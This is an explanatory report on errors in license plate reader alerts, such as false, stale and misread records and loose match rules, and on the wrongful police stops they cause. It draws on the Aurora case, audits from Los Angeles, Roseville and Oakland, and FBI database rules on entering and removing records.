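# Oversight and error correction in automated enforcement: when a database match sends the police

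## How a database record becomes a police stop or an arrest

Automated enforcement uses machines to compare people and vehicles with official lists and identify whom police or other officials should stop. The most widespread is the plate reader, a camera with software that turns an image of a number plate into text and searches a list for it. Face recognition systems match faces, and warrant databases match names. When the list entry and the match are both correct, police find a stolen car or a fugitive they would otherwise have missed, but an error in either can lead them to stop, and sometimes jail, someone who has done nothing wrong.

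Plate readers have been in use since at least the late 1990s and are now common police equipment in the United States. According to CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong*, every police department serving more than a million people reported using them in a federal survey, as did 90% of sheriff's offices with 500 or more deputies. Congress has set no national rules for them.

### From record to action

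A stop that starts with a database goes through seven steps.

1. A police agency enters a record: this plate, from this state, belongs to a stolen vehicle of this type and colour. That agency, the entering agency, is also responsible for removing the record later.
2. Software copies the record to the list that the cameras use. For plates this is a hot list, which Providence Police Department's *Automated License Plate Readers* describes as a compilation from one or more databases, including the National Crime Information Center (the FBI's national database) and state motor vehicle records. For faces or names it is a watchlist.
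3. A machine reads a passing plate, or scans a face, and looks for a match.
4. If it finds one, it sends an alert, which police also call a hit. A Colorado police policy, *Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR) System* (2019), allows for alerts on a plate number or on a person associated with it, and of course that person may not be the one driving.
5. Someone checks the alert against the original record, or doesn't.
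6. Officers act. They may follow the car, pull it over, or order everyone out at gunpoint.
7. Someone corrects whatever was wrong, or doesn't, in which case the next camera sends the same alert.

A false alert is an alert about a person or vehicle that is not wanted, whatever the cause. There are five kinds of causes, which arise at different steps. The examples below come from the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026), a collection of cases by a public-interest law firm that represents residents suing two cities over their plate readers.

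| Error | What is wrong | Where it enters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| False record | The entry was wrong from the start | Entry | Officers in Jefferson County, Colorado, put an innocent driver's plate on a hot list by mistake, and police pulled her over repeatedly (2025) |
| Stale record | The entry was once right, and nobody removed it when the facts changed | Copying or correction | Police had recovered a stolen rental car but not updated the list; officers in Hercules, California, held its new driver and his brother at gunpoint (2018) |
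| Misread or misidentification | The machine turns the plate into the wrong text, or takes one face or vehicle for another | Matching | A camera in Toledo, Ohio, read a 7 as a 2 (2024) |
| Incomplete match rule | The machine reads correctly but compares too few fields | Matching | A camera in Sedgwick County, Kansas, did not distinguish temporary from permanent plates (2023) |
| Misinterpretation | The machine's output is correct, and a person draws the wrong conclusion from it | Checking | Police in San Diego searched for a red Alfa Romeo, found one, and arrested the people in it; it was a different red Alfa Romeo (2025) |

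A check that catches one kind of error can be useless against another. An officer who compares the plate on the road with the text of the alert will notice that a 7 was misread as a 2. The same check on the rental car in Hercules would have found a match, because the plate was on the list. Brian Hofer, the driver in that case, who now runs a privacy organisation, told CBS News that manual verification is necessary but still fails when the plate correctly matches an incorrect entry. To catch a stale record, someone has to check with the agency that entered it. CBS News investigated wrongful stops for six months, verified more than a dozen, and found that machine and human mistakes often combined.

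### Aurora, Colorado, 2020

Several of the officers at the scene of the best-documented case misclassified it, and the Institute for Justice later did too, although the police chief and most news reports explained it correctly.

On the morning of 2 August 2020, two police officers in Aurora, a suburb of Denver, stopped a woman and four girls aged 6 to 17 because a plate reader at a nearby junction had flagged their blue Dodge SUV as stolen. The stolen vehicle was a yellow Honda motorcycle whose Montana plate had the same characters as the SUV's Colorado plate. The woman was parked and looking on her phone for an open nail salon when the officers pulled up behind her with guns drawn. They ordered everyone out and made them lie face down on the pavement.

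The case file, Aurora Police Department's *General Offense Hardcopy* (2021), contains reports by a dozen officers that make it possible to trace the error. The sheriff's office of Weld County, Colorado, had entered the record on 6 April with the right state, make, colour and vehicle type, and had validated it on 23 July, ten days before the stop. The camera also read the SUV's plate correctly. The match rule was at fault. Police chief Vanessa Wilson told 9NEWS that the readers "just read the numbers" and did not register the state or whether a plate belonged to a motorcycle.

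A loose rule like that has some merit, because the state's name on a license plate is often in small or decorative lettering, and a system that had to read it would presumably miss some stolen cars. But the rule is tolerable only if a person compares the missing fields every time, before anyone acts.

Police in Aurora had several chances to check the record behind the alert. The SUV had set off the same alert several times in July, and the officer who made the stop remembered this, but nobody seems to have looked up the record in those weeks. On the day of the stop, he kept the alert's photograph on his screen and checked that the car in front of him had the same plate and was a blue Dodge. The car was almost certain to match, because the photograph was of the same SUV, taken by the camera that had flagged it. The comparison could confirm that he had found the car that set off the alert,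 but not that the car was stolen.

He also asked the dispatcher, but accounts differ on when. A sergeant who was listening to the radio wrote that the officers asked whether the plate or the vehicle was stolen, heard "the vehicle", and then announced a high-risk stop, in which officers call for backup, draw their guns and order the occupants out. According to the officer's own report, the dispatcher confirmed the theft only after the officer had begun to restrain the driver, and corrected that confirmation shortly afterwards.

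Another officer, still driving to the scene, settled the matter by running the plate. The query returned both the registration of the blue Dodge and the theft record of the yellow motorcycle with its Montana plate, and he reported the discrepancy over the radio. The double result may also explain the dispatcher's first answer, since anyone who scanned it for the word "stolen" would have found it. Checking the alert against the full record could have caught the error, but only if someone read the state and vehicle type as well as the status. Wilson said that her officers should have confirmed the theft before the stop, as many departments require.

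The stop continued after the officers were told of the error. According to the prosecutors' review, as reported in Denver7's *No charges for Aurora officers who handcuffed Black family*, the dispatcher told the officers about the motorcycle just after they had handcuffed the driver. One officer then put her in the back of the patrol car, and the other, a trainee two days out of the academy, handcuffed two of the girls. The officer wrote in his report that everyone was freed once he knew of the mistake. But Reason's *The Cops Who Drew Guns and Forced an Innocent Family To Lie*, which draws on body camera video, reports that the driver was released six minutes after he learned of it. Another officer wrote that the shouting had kept her from hearing much of the radio traffic. A correction sent during a stop like this has to reach every officer at the scene, and the stop itself makes that difficult.

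Police also misdiagnosed the error afterward. Several officers called it a misread. A lieutenant who had not had time to look into it guessed that the record was out of date, which was reasonable because the SUV had been stolen in February and recovered three days later, as the driver had said. Both explanations were wrong. The list ignored which state had issued a plate, so the SUV matched a motorcycle with the same plate number. The cause matters because the right fix depends on it. The officer emailed a request to remove the SUV from the system as a misread. If the technicians simply deleted the plate number, they also stopped looking for the motorcycle and left the system able to confuse the next two vehicles with matching numbers from different states. The Institute for Justice still lists the Aurora case as a misread.

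Aurora's current cameras record a vehicle's colour and make as well as its plate, according to the Aurora Police Department's *Camera Technology*. If the match rule compares those fields, software could reject a blue Dodge when the record is for a yellow Honda.

### Reasonable suspicion and probable cause

Under US law, an officer may briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion, which requires specific facts that point to a crime, more than a hunch. An arrest requires probable cause, which means enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe that the suspect has committed a crime. Courts judge both by what the officer knew at the time, so a stop based on a false alert can be lawful even if the person stopped is innocent.

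In Aurora, prosecutors and the family disagreed about whether the police had probable cause for the stop. Prosecutors, who were deciding whether the officers had committed a crime, concluded that the officer "had probable cause to believe the vehicle was stolen" and no reasonable way to know otherwise when he began the stop, though they called what happened "unacceptable and preventable". The family's lawsuit, quoted in Denverite's *When Aurora Police held four children on the ground at gunpoint* (2021), claimed that the officers had neither probable cause nor reasonable suspicion. The prosecutors' view is easier to accept if the dispatcher did confirm the theft before the stop. But Sentinel Colorado's *No charges for Aurora cops who drew guns on handcuffed Black girls* gives a reason to doubt it, which is that the officers had not checked the national database, where they would have seen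 the mismatch. The city settled for $1.9 million in February 2024, so no court decided the question.

### When the consequence is physical

Wrong entries in official databases do harm in many settings, but the person affected usually gets a letter first. A driver mistakenly charged a toll, one of the milder plate-reader errors, can dispute the charge before paying. The Aurora stop left no time for an appeal. The call log opens at 10:55, and a note of three people "at gun point" appears ahead of an entry stamped just before 10:58.

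The driver correctly told the officer that the car was her sister's and that the theft was long past, and she offered to show him the registration. He answered that it was a stolen vehicle. As far as he could tell, a thief might have said much the same. Leaving the check until the stop is a problem because the alert makes the driver, who has the best information, the person the officer is least likely to believe.

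The harm from a mistaken stop is hard to undo. Slevin (2024), in *Family of Black girls handcuffed, held at gunpoint by Colorado police*, reported that officers kept their guns drawn for about three and a half minutes and took the handcuffs off the girls after about eight and a half. The youngest girl, whom her mother had known as joyous, became withdrawn and would not talk about the stop. The settlement came three and a half years later. In Toledo, after the camera read a 7 as a 2, officers held the driver at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours. Others in the Institute for Justice's collection spent much longer in jail: 12 days in Port Canaveral, Florida; 13 in Volusia County, Florida, until a lawyer proved the driver's innocence; and 30 in Atlanta. Michael Soyfer, a lawyer at the institute, warns that a misunderstanding at one of these stops could turn deadly, though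 none of the listed cases describes a death.

A bad record can also cause repeated stops. Police repeatedly pulled over three Colorado drivers in the collection because officers had mistakenly put the drivers' plates on a hot list. The plate stays on the list after an officer apologises and lets the driver go, so it can trigger another stop when the car passes the next camera.

### What the collected cases can and cannot show

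The Institute for Justice built its tally from media reports and court records. It counts only cases involving stationary plate readers, and excludes traffic cameras, toll cameras and readers mounted on police cars. The institute's article, last updated on 20 July 2026, reports at least 27 cases since 2018, most of them since 2023. In nearly two-thirds of the cases, officers realised their mistake only after pointing guns at innocent people. Machine errors caused about one-third of all the cases. In the rest, officers had entered wrong information or misinterpreted the system's output.

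The institute calculated those shares from 27 cases and has not updated them, though the list under the article has since grown to 36 entries and then, by late November 2026, to 37. Of the 37 short descriptions, 17, a little under half, mention drawn guns or detention at gunpoint, although a two-sentence description may leave out a gun.

The entries also cover different kinds of events. One is a batch of 1,427 alerts sent to police in Roseville, California, rather than a stop. In several others, police seem to have started from a crime and searched camera images for a car, without using a hot list. Separating machine error from human error is also partly a matter of judgement. The Aurora case counts as a misread, although the camera read the plate correctly and people had chosen the rule that ignored the state. With 27 cases, reclassifying one changes a category's share by nearly four percentage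 points.

The tally still shows that all five kinds of error happen, that they happen in many states and with several manufacturers' cameras, and that human mistakes are at least as much of the problem as poor camera optics. It cannot give an error rate, which would require knowing how many alerts police received and how many stops they made because of them. The institute found only one jurisdiction, Oak Park, Illinois, that regularly published reports of such errors. The tally is also incomplete, since it includes only cases that a reporter or a court noticed. The institute thinks its figure is an undercount, perhaps by a wide margin, and that is very likely right. The tally probably also overstates the share of cases involving guns, because a driver whom police let go after a brief, polite stop has little reason to call a newspaper or a lawyer.

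Charles Fain Lehman, a supporter of plate readers at the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, has compiled a database of crimes that the cameras helped to solve. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny* calls the database impressive. But comparing these successes with the collected errors doesn't show how likely the next alert is to be right.

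## Measuring how many alerts are wrong

In statistics, *precision* is the share of alerts that are right. If a police department receives 100 alerts and 60 of them concern vehicles that are wanted, the alerts' precision is 60%. Companies that sell plate readers usually advertise the share of plates that their cameras read correctly, but a system can do well on that measure and still send mostly false alerts.

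### Accuracy per read and precision per alert

Nearly every car that passes a camera is of no interest to the police. When the camera misreads one of these cars, usually nothing happens, because the wrong text isn't on the hot list either. Occasionally it is, and with enough traffic these coincidences can outnumber the wanted cars. Their expected number is a simple product:

*false alerts from misreads = reads × misread rate × chance that the wrong text is on the hot list*

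Flock Safety, the leading US supplier of plate readers, advertises more than 20 billion reads a month on its page *National LPR Network*. According to the Institute for Justice, the company claims that its cameras capture 93% of plates accurately. The other 7% would be 1.4 billion misreads a month. The share of those misreads that match a plate on a hot list is unknown. As an illustration, they would cause 140,000 false alerts a month if one in 10,000 matched, and 14,000 if one in 100,000 did.

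That chance depends partly on choices the police make. A longer hot list or a looser match rule raises it. According to an explanation quoted in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026), Flock's system would match a car with the plate 34 10 DTM to a hot list entry for 34 DTM because police sometimes have only part of a plate and want an alert even when only some characters match. The Institute for Justice found that some officers also enter several variants of one plate, partly to allow for camera errors. Each variant may be somebody else's plate. Cameras tend to confuse particular characters, such as 0 with O and 2 with 7, so a driver whose plate is one such character away from a stolen car's may set off alerts repeatedly.

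But the 7% figure may overstate the misreads that can trigger alerts. According to Flock Safety's *License Plate Reader Policy*, the system does not send users low-confidence reads. If the company's 7% includes those reads, fewer than 1.4 billion misreads a month are checked against a hot list.

Precision also depends on how many wanted vehicles drive past. The table below changes only the traffic. The camera still reads 93% of plates correctly, and the assumed chance is still one in 10,000.

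| Wanted vehicles per million reads | Right alerts | False alerts from misreads | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| 10 | 9.3 | 7 | 57% |
| 1 | 0.93 | 7 | 12% |

A camera on a street with few stolen cars will have a larger share of wrong alerts than an identical camera in an area with many. If one read in a million is of a wanted vehicle, only about half the alerts would be right even from a camera that reads 99% of plates correctly. The real share would be lower, because these figures assume that every record in the database is correct. A police chief therefore can't assume that a camera's alerts will be right as often as they are in another city that uses the same equipment.

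It is also unclear what Flock's accuracy figure measures. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* reports that the company's claims have ranged from 93% to 99% over time. Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* cites a claim of more than 96% of characters in optimal conditions. If errors struck each character independently, 96% accuracy per character would leave only 75% of seven-character plates entirely right (0.96⁷). Errors probably cluster on dirty or half-hidden plates, which would make that share higher, but character accuracy still isn't the same as plate accuracy.

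Flock's most flattering figure is that only nine alerts in a million are flagged as inaccurate. The trade magazine Security Management attributes the figure to the company's website and says it could not verify it. The figure counts only errors that were flagged, and an officer who sees at a glance that an alert is wrong may well ignore it and report nothing. Police in Roseville, California, counted 1,011 misread alerts in two years. At nine per million, it would take about 112 million alerts to produce that many flagged errors.

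### The Los Angeles audit

Los Angeles has a much better count, though still a partial one. The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (10 July 2026) covers August and September 2025. The LAPD gets its plate readers from three companies. About 1,500 police cars have an Axon in-car video camera that also reads plates, and around 140 of those cars also have a Motorola reader on the roof. Another 298 cameras, from Motorola and Flock, are on poles, and seven are on trailers.

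The auditors could trace what officers did after an alert only for the Axon in-car cameras. These are their main counts:

| What the auditors counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Plate reads by the department's cameras | 210,568,103 |
| Alerts from in-car cameras | 50,180 in one place, 50,183 in another |
| Different plates in those alerts | 5,911 |
| Correct plate match, with "no action taken" as the outcome | 4,575 |
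| Correct plate match, but a wrong or inconsistent entry for the action | 1,182 |
| Correct plate match, but the vehicle was not stolen | 161 |
| Stolen vehicles recovered | 337 |
| Stolen plates found on vehicles not reported stolen | 24 |
| Stops that led to arrests | 68, with 74 people arrested |
| Pursuits | 9 |

The outcome shows whether the theft record was right for two of these groups. Officers recovered a stolen vehicle in 337 cases, and the vehicle turned out not to be stolen in 161, so about 32% of these 498 alerts were false. Oak Park, Illinois, published a similar share for stops, a third or more in a typical reporting period, according to the Institute for Justice.

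So roughly one in three alerts was false among those where the camera had read the plate correctly and officers had found out whether the car was stolen. This ratio does not apply to all alerts, because it leaves out every misread, the 4,575 plates with no recorded action, and vehicles that were on a hot list for some reason other than theft, such as a missing person. Axon's software prompts officers to say whether the plate match is correct, so the department may well have a count of misreads, but the LAPD Office of the Inspector General gives none.

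Even among alerts with known outcomes, the false share depends on which outcomes are counted. The 24 stolen plates were correct alerts, and so presumably were most of the 68 stops that led to arrests. If none of these overlaps with the 337 recovered vehicles, adding them lowers the false share from 32% to 27%. The 161 false alerts are 2.7% of all 5,911 plates, but that figure probably understates the record errors, because it assumes that every plate nobody followed up was on the list for a good reason. An officer who looked up a plate, saw that the owner had the car back and drove on might have left the entry as "no action taken".

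### How news reports misread the audit

The audit doesn't support the claim in 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* that police pulled over 161 innocent people, though the article's headline became the usual summary. The auditors wrote that "subsequent investigations" found the vehicles were not stolen, and an investigation can be a stop at gunpoint or a query on the police car's computer. Department policy requires officers to try to verify an alert before stopping anyone, so they probably resolved some of the 161 cases without a stop. Others must have been stops, but nobody has published how many.

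The claim became stronger as other outlets repeated it. Slashdot's *How Accurate Are Flock's AI-Powered License-Reading Cameras?* quotes the news site Futurism as reporting that each of the 161 alerts ended with officers pulling over an innocent driver, and that the cameras have an "error rate of 32.3 percent". That figure is the share of false alerts among the 498 with a known outcome, but the cameras had read the plates correctly in all 161 false alerts.

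The false alerts came from Axon's in-car cameras, which compared plates with lists kept by the state justice department, the LAPD and the county sheriff. Straight Arrow News' *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* wrongly attributes them to Flock. The mistake is easy to make because officers search Axon's plate data through Flock's software, and the department let its Flock contract expire just as the audit came out. But it could mislead a city choosing equipment, since a different brand of camera, or even a perfect one, would have sent the same 161 alerts if it used the same lists.

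The errors were in the records, and the LAPD said in a reply quoted by 404 Media that this happened mostly because other agencies or owners were slow to clear a plate after a car had been found. There may be a few exceptions, because a footnote in the audit lists the registration state among the things a plate reader can get wrong. An officer who confirmed only the letters and numbers could have logged a mix-up like the one in Aurora as a correct match.

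We cannot tell from the audit how many reads it takes to produce one alert, or one false alert, because the 210 million reads come from the department's whole camera network, while the alerts come only from the in-car cameras. Someone defending the system could misuse these figures by dividing the 161 false alerts by all 210 million reads, which gives an impressively low rate of one false alert per 1.3 million reads.

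### Why the log can't answer the question

The LAPD Office of the Inspector General warned that its data "cannot be considered a complete or accurate measure" of what officers did. One problem is that the menu on which officers record the outcome of an alert allows only one choice. If an officer chooses nothing, the software enters "no action taken". That entry covers 77% of the plates, and it can mean that the officer was busy with another call, could not turn round safely, was out of the car when the alert sounded, or acted on the alert but forgot to record the outcome. The log doesn't show whether police acted on these alerts or whether the cars were wanted, so it can't confirm 404 Media's interpretation that police had taken no action against 4,575 cars.

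Duplicate alerts are another problem. A police car with both kinds of reader gets two alerts for one plate, and the roof reader's software has no place to record an outcome. When several police cars drive to the same stop, each car's camera reads the plate again and each crew can enter its own version of events. This partly explains why 5,911 plates produced about 50,000 alerts, an average of more than eight per plate. The 1,182 wrong or inconsistent entries, equal to a fifth of the number of plates, come largely from crews describing the same event.

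The arrests show how far this distorts the totals, because the auditors checked them against body camera video and police reports. The log's 85 entries for arrests or criminal charges came from only 68 stops, so the raw log overstated the count by a quarter. The auditors describe no such check for the 161 vehicles that were not stolen. The totals are also inconsistent, because the plates with no action, the wrong entries and the vehicles that were not stolen add up to 5,918, seven more than the number of plates, even without the recovered cars.

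The department therefore can't say what share of its alerts was wrong, although it has an outcome entry for all 50,180. The inspector general recommended a standard way of documenting stops that begin with an alert. This would show how many of the next 161 drivers police actually pull over, but would provide no information about alerts that lead to no stop, which are the great majority.

### Roseville counted misreads

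Los Angeles lacks a count of misreads, but the Roseville Police Department has published one. Of 1,427 alerts about stolen vehicles or felonies in 2023 and 2024, the department found that 1,011, or 71%, were misreads and 416 were correct matches.

The Roseville department's 71% "misread rate" is a share of alerts, while the 7% implied by Flock's own claim is a share of all plates that pass, so both could be true of the same cameras. That would require the text from a misread plate to be about 32 times as likely to be on the hot list as a passing car is to be wanted, for example one in 3,100 against one in 100,000. It is impossible to say whether this was so in Roseville without the number of reads. According to TechSpot, Flock instead attributed the rate to an atypical camera setup. If that is right, the cameras there misread more plates than usual.

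Roseville's precision was at most 29%, the share of alerts that were correct matches. A correct match means only that the plate on the car is the plate on the list, and the department doesn't say how many of those 416 records were still valid. If they were wrong as often as the alerts with known outcomes in Los Angeles, precision would drop to about 20%. This is only an illustration, since the cities' records may differ, but it shows how many wrong alerts a count of misreads can leave out.

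The department says none of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest. Its dispatchers compare the photograph with the hot list entry before officers look for the car. Low precision did little harm to drivers in Roseville because dispatchers checked every alert. That was easily manageable at about two alerts a day, but it depends on the volume staying low.

Jalopnik also reports that Roseville's cameras failed to alert police to some wanted vehicles. Precision doesn't measure these misses. A department could raise its precision by making the match rule so strict that the system missed most stolen cars, so it should also count known misses.

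### Oakland counted neither

Oakland operates on a much larger scale. The police department's annual report, included in the June edition of Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026), gives 638,747,333 reads and 1,099,837 alerts from 290 Flock cameras in 2025. That is one alert for every 581 reads, or about 3,000 alerts a day. A single dispatcher working around the clock and checking alerts as Roseville's dispatchers do would have 29 seconds for each.

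Oakland responded by turning off notifications for stolen vehicles and stolen plates, because the department says it cannot respond to them on top of its emergency calls. It would like to receive them only in quieter hours, but Flock has not yet built that feature. Stolen plates account for 620,331 of the year's alerts and stolen vehicles for 33,235, together 59% of the total. If the notifications were off all year, most of Oakland's million alerts were logged without any officer seeing them at the time.

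Another 330,905 alerts came from other agencies' lists, and those agencies don't always tell Oakland what came of them. The department's own list produced 111,587. Officers do respond to alerts for felony vehicles. The report gives 92,326 of these for 2025 and 3,779 for 2024, but the figures seem to be mixed up, because the official hot lists produced 657,345 alerts in 2025, which is exactly the sum of the stolen plates, the stolen vehicles and 3,779. The difference matters to anyone planning a check, since 3,779 felony alerts a year is about ten a day and 92,326 is about 253.

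One car can also trigger many alerts, so a million alerts could involve far fewer cars. According to Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*, critic Bryan Culbertson argued that only around 3,000 vehicles had been stolen in the period. That would make about 11 stolen-vehicle alerts per car, close to the roughly eight alerts per plate in Los Angeles, although cars stolen elsewhere also pass through Oakland.

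The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission received a count of 425 "success stories", with 162 arrests. Dividing 425 by the million alerts would not measure precision, because officers never pursued most of the alerts and some of the successes began with a search of stored images. The outcome figures count arrests, recovered vehicles and guns, but not wrong alerts. The department audited a random sample of about 500 searches to check whether officers had entered a case number and a type of crime. It could have sampled alerts the same way, since its policy already requires officers to log a disposition for every stop that follows a hot list alert.

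The commissioners approved the report by five votes to none on 4 June 2026, finding that the benefits of the cameras outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are safe. The draft minutes, in the July edition of the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026), record a discussion of search procedures and data sharing but none of wrong alerts. Without an error count, the commissioners had little basis for judging how much wrong alerts add to those costs.

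### The minimum data

Los Angeles counted correct reads that led to wrong records, Roseville counted misreads, and Oakland counted successes. To compute precision by cause of error, a department needs all of this for the same set of alerts. It should first combine alerts about one plate and one record within a short period, say an hour, into a single event, so that five police cars at one scene don't count as five errors. For each event it then needs:

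1. the camera, the photograph, the text and state that the software read, and a person's verdict on whether they are right;
2. the matching record, with its entering agency, the reason for the entry, and the state, type, make and colour of the wanted vehicle;
3. the status of the record when the alert went out: valid, out of date, or wrong from the start;
4. what officers did, including whether they stopped anyone, with "no entry" as the default and "no action" as a separate choice;
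5. what they found.

Reviewers can identify misreads from the photograph and text. They can use the full record to spot an incomplete match rule, as when a motorcycle's plate matches an SUV's, and the status to tell stale records from false ones. If an alert is wrong in more than one way, the log should keep every cause, because fixing only one may not prevent the next wrong alert. Misinterpretation by an officer is harder to capture, since the alert itself may be accurate. Finding it requires comparing what officers did with what they found.

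The department should also count the reads from the same cameras. Dividing misread alerts by reads gives the share of reads that produce a false alert because of a misread. The department can use this share to estimate how many such alerts another hundred cameras would bring, provided that the traffic and the list stay similar. The share equals the misread rate multiplied by the chance that a misread plate number is on the list, but the estimate doesn't require knowing the two factors separately.

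Officers don't need to fill in a long form for every alert, because a random sample of 400 events estimates precision to within about five percentage points, whether the department had 5,911 events or a million. The sample has to include alerts that nobody acted on, or it will repeat the gap in the Los Angeles figures. It gives only a rough idea of rare causes, because an error behind 3% of alerts would turn up about 12 times in 400. Reviewers also have to ask about the record straight away or work from a saved history, because once the entering agency has cleared a stale record, the current database will no longer show that the plate was on the list when the camera read it.

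## Entering, updating and removing records

Preventing false alerts that come from wrong records, like the 161 in Los Angeles, is clerical work. It means entering the right plate and removing it from the list when the car is found or the police are no longer interested in it.

### What the FBI requires

The FBI's National Crime Information Center (NCIC) feeds many American hot lists. Each agency is responsible for the accuracy of the records it enters and must have someone available at all hours to answer questions about them, according to the FBI's *Introduction* (7 July 2026), the opening chapter of the NCIC operating manual.

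Police need a theft report to record a car as stolen. According to UCJIS's *NCIC Entry* (2020), a set of training slides for Utah's criminal justice database, the record must include the car's year, make and style, the date of the theft, a case number, and at least one identifying number, such as the plate or the vehicle identification number. Colour is not required, so a record may not include it for software to compare with the car.

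In some states each car has two plates with the same number, and a thief may take only one. According to the FBI's *License Plate File* (2026), police may then enter the stolen plate's number only after the owner has assured them that nobody will use the remaining plate on a vehicle. Otherwise cameras would flag the owner's car.

A second person must check each new record against the investigative report. Police in Illinois have 24 hours to do this, according to the Illinois State Police's *LEADS Daily Bulletin* (2025). The FBI also tells agencies to check stolen vehicles and plates against motor vehicle registration files before entering them, if possible.

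An agency with electronic files may have software do the second check by comparing its own database with the NCIC. This catches a plate number that changed in the transfer, but not a clerk's typing error in the agency's database, because the FBI treats that database as the source document and both copies would contain the same error.

The entering agency must remove a record immediately once it has documentation that the record is no longer valid. If another agency finds the car, that agency marks the record as located. The FBI relies on validation to catch forgotten records. Each month the system selects the records that agencies entered three months earlier, so October's entries come up in January. The entering agency must review the record and its documents, and consult the victim, the court or someone else who would know whether it is still valid. If the agency can't reach anyone, it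 decides based on the best information it has. Most records come up for validation again every year, but states can ask that their vehicle and plate records be validated only once.

The system eventually removes a record that nobody validates. Suppose police record a car as stolen on 1 October, the owner gets it back on 4 October, and nobody clears the record. The record comes up for validation in early January. If the agency doesn't validate it, the system sends a warning in early February and retires the record in early March, so the owner could spend five months driving a car still listed as stolen.

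Validation therefore can't replace prompt removal, and audits are a weak way to enforce prompt removal. State authorities audit every agency once every three years, and the FBI audits each state authority and a sample of local agencies on the same cycle. An auditor who checks the records on file that day is unlikely to notice that a record removed the previous spring had been stale for two weeks. A police department can find such delays from its own files, without waiting for an audit, by comparing the date of each recovery with the date the record was removed.

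### The exemption from the Privacy Act

Drivers can't use the federal Privacy Act to enforce any of this. The act requires federal agencies to keep the records they use to make decisions about people accurate, relevant, timely and complete. The FBI rule *Privacy Act of 1974; Implementation* (2003), which took effect on 24 March 2003, exempted the NCIC from that duty.

The FBI argued that a duty of accuracy would restrict investigators' judgement. It said that it is impossible to know in advance which information is accurate or relevant, and that a detail that seems out of date may become important as an investigation goes on. It also said that it could not ensure compliance, because the vast majority of the records come from other agencies.

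A coalition letter published by the ACLU (2003) asked the White House budget office to review the rule. By then, the NCIC held more than 39 million records, available to over 80,000 law enforcement agencies. The FBI had operated it for thirty years with the accuracy requirement in place, which is strong evidence against the claim that compliance is impossible.

The argument about investigations also fits some files better than others. It suits the FBI's central investigative records, which the same rule exempted, because a stray fact in them may well matter years later. But once a stolen car is back with its owner, no later discovery will make the theft record useful again. The FBI has a stronger case about other agencies' records, since it can't practically contact the owner of every stolen car in the country. But that is a reason to hold the entering agencies responsible, which the Privacy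 Act doesn't do for local police because it covers only federal agencies.

In *Privacy Act of 1974; Implementation* (2020), the FBI reconsidered the exemption and kept it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, had objected that the database was known to be unreliable and that people had no system for redress. The FBI replied that what matters is the steps an agency takes to promote accuracy, and listed validation, audits and the requirement to confirm a record with the entering agency before an arrest. It also pointed to its procedure for requests to see and amend records. But the NCIC is also exempt from the act's provisions on access and amendment, and the FBI waives those exemptions only at its "sole discretion".

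### How long an entry should last

The national rules don't govern entries that police make only in their own lists. The LAPD's cameras compare plates with three lists, which the LAPD Office of the Inspector General describes:

| List | Who removes an entry | When it expires |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Justice | The agency that entered it | It stays until someone finds the car and the agency removes the entry |
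| LAPD, manual entries | LAPD | After three days |
| Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department | The sheriff's department | No automatic expiry |

The LAPD has a unit of civilian employees, on duty around the clock, that adds stolen cars to the state list and removes them. It can do this only for the LAPD's own entries. If a suburban police department forgets to remove a car, the unit can't remove it, and LAPD officers will keep getting alerts for it.

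The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department follows stricter rules for warrants than for its own list of license plates. Its *Warrant Validation Procedures for Records Personnel* requires staff to validate a national record within 30 days of notification and a second person to verify every entry. A plate on the department's list with no expiry date stays there until someone remembers to remove it.

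Any expiry date also deletes accurate records. In the LAPD alerts with known outcomes, officers recovered about two stolen vehicles for every vehicle that turned out not to be stolen. Deleting all the records behind those alerts would have been worthwhile only if the average wrong alert did more than twice as much harm as the average recovery did good. An alert does very little harm if an officer resolves it with a query, but a stop at gunpoint does a great deal. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General found that officers used high-risk tactics in 46 of the 68 stops that led to arrests. Stops of innocent drivers may have been gentler on average, but nobody has counted those stops.

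A good expiry rule would do better than deleting everything, because it would remove mainly records that have become doubtful. Choosing the expiry date requires knowing the ages of the records behind correct and mistaken alerts, which the LAPD Office of the Inspector General doesn't give. If most of the 161 cars had been back with their owners for only days before the alert, faster removal of their records would have prevented most of the alerts, while an expiry date of several months would have prevented few.

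An accurate record also becomes weaker evidence against the driver as it ages. The FBI warns that two years after a theft, the person in the car may well be an innocent buyer, so the record alone is not enough for an arrest, though it may still be enough to return the car to its owner.

Using the same expiry period for every list would therefore be a mistake. Three days is reasonable for an entry that an officer makes during an investigation, because the officer can renew it in seconds and will know if the case has changed. It is far too short for theft reports, since many cars are missing for longer and a clerk would have to call their owners twice a week. Police could instead keep a theft record past its expiry date but change the alert to an instruction to contact the entering agency and not to stop the car on the record alone. They would miss fewer thieves this way than by deleting the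 record.

### Records that nobody removed

Milwaukee police flagged Amber Newell's car in July 2026 in connection with a homicide she had nothing to do with. They arrested her and impounded the car. She got it back about two weeks later, and almost immediately a Flock camera set off another alert.

The Brookfield Police Department (2026) says its officers learned on 6 August that a car linked to a homicide was nearby and that the suspect was believed to be armed. They made a high-risk stop on Interstate 94 and detained two people. CBS 58's *Driver speaks after she was arrested twice when vehicle was mistakenly flagged* reports that a baby and Newell's 12-year-old daughter were also in the car, and that Newell told the officers so. Milwaukee police then told Brookfield that they were no longer interested in the car.

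Newell had the papers for the car's release with her. CBS 58's *'Constant issue'* describes body camera video in which an officer answers that the car is "still entered in the system as being used in a homicide". Another officer calls such alerts a "constant issue". That suggests Newell's case was not isolated, but we can't tell from one roadside remark how often this happens.

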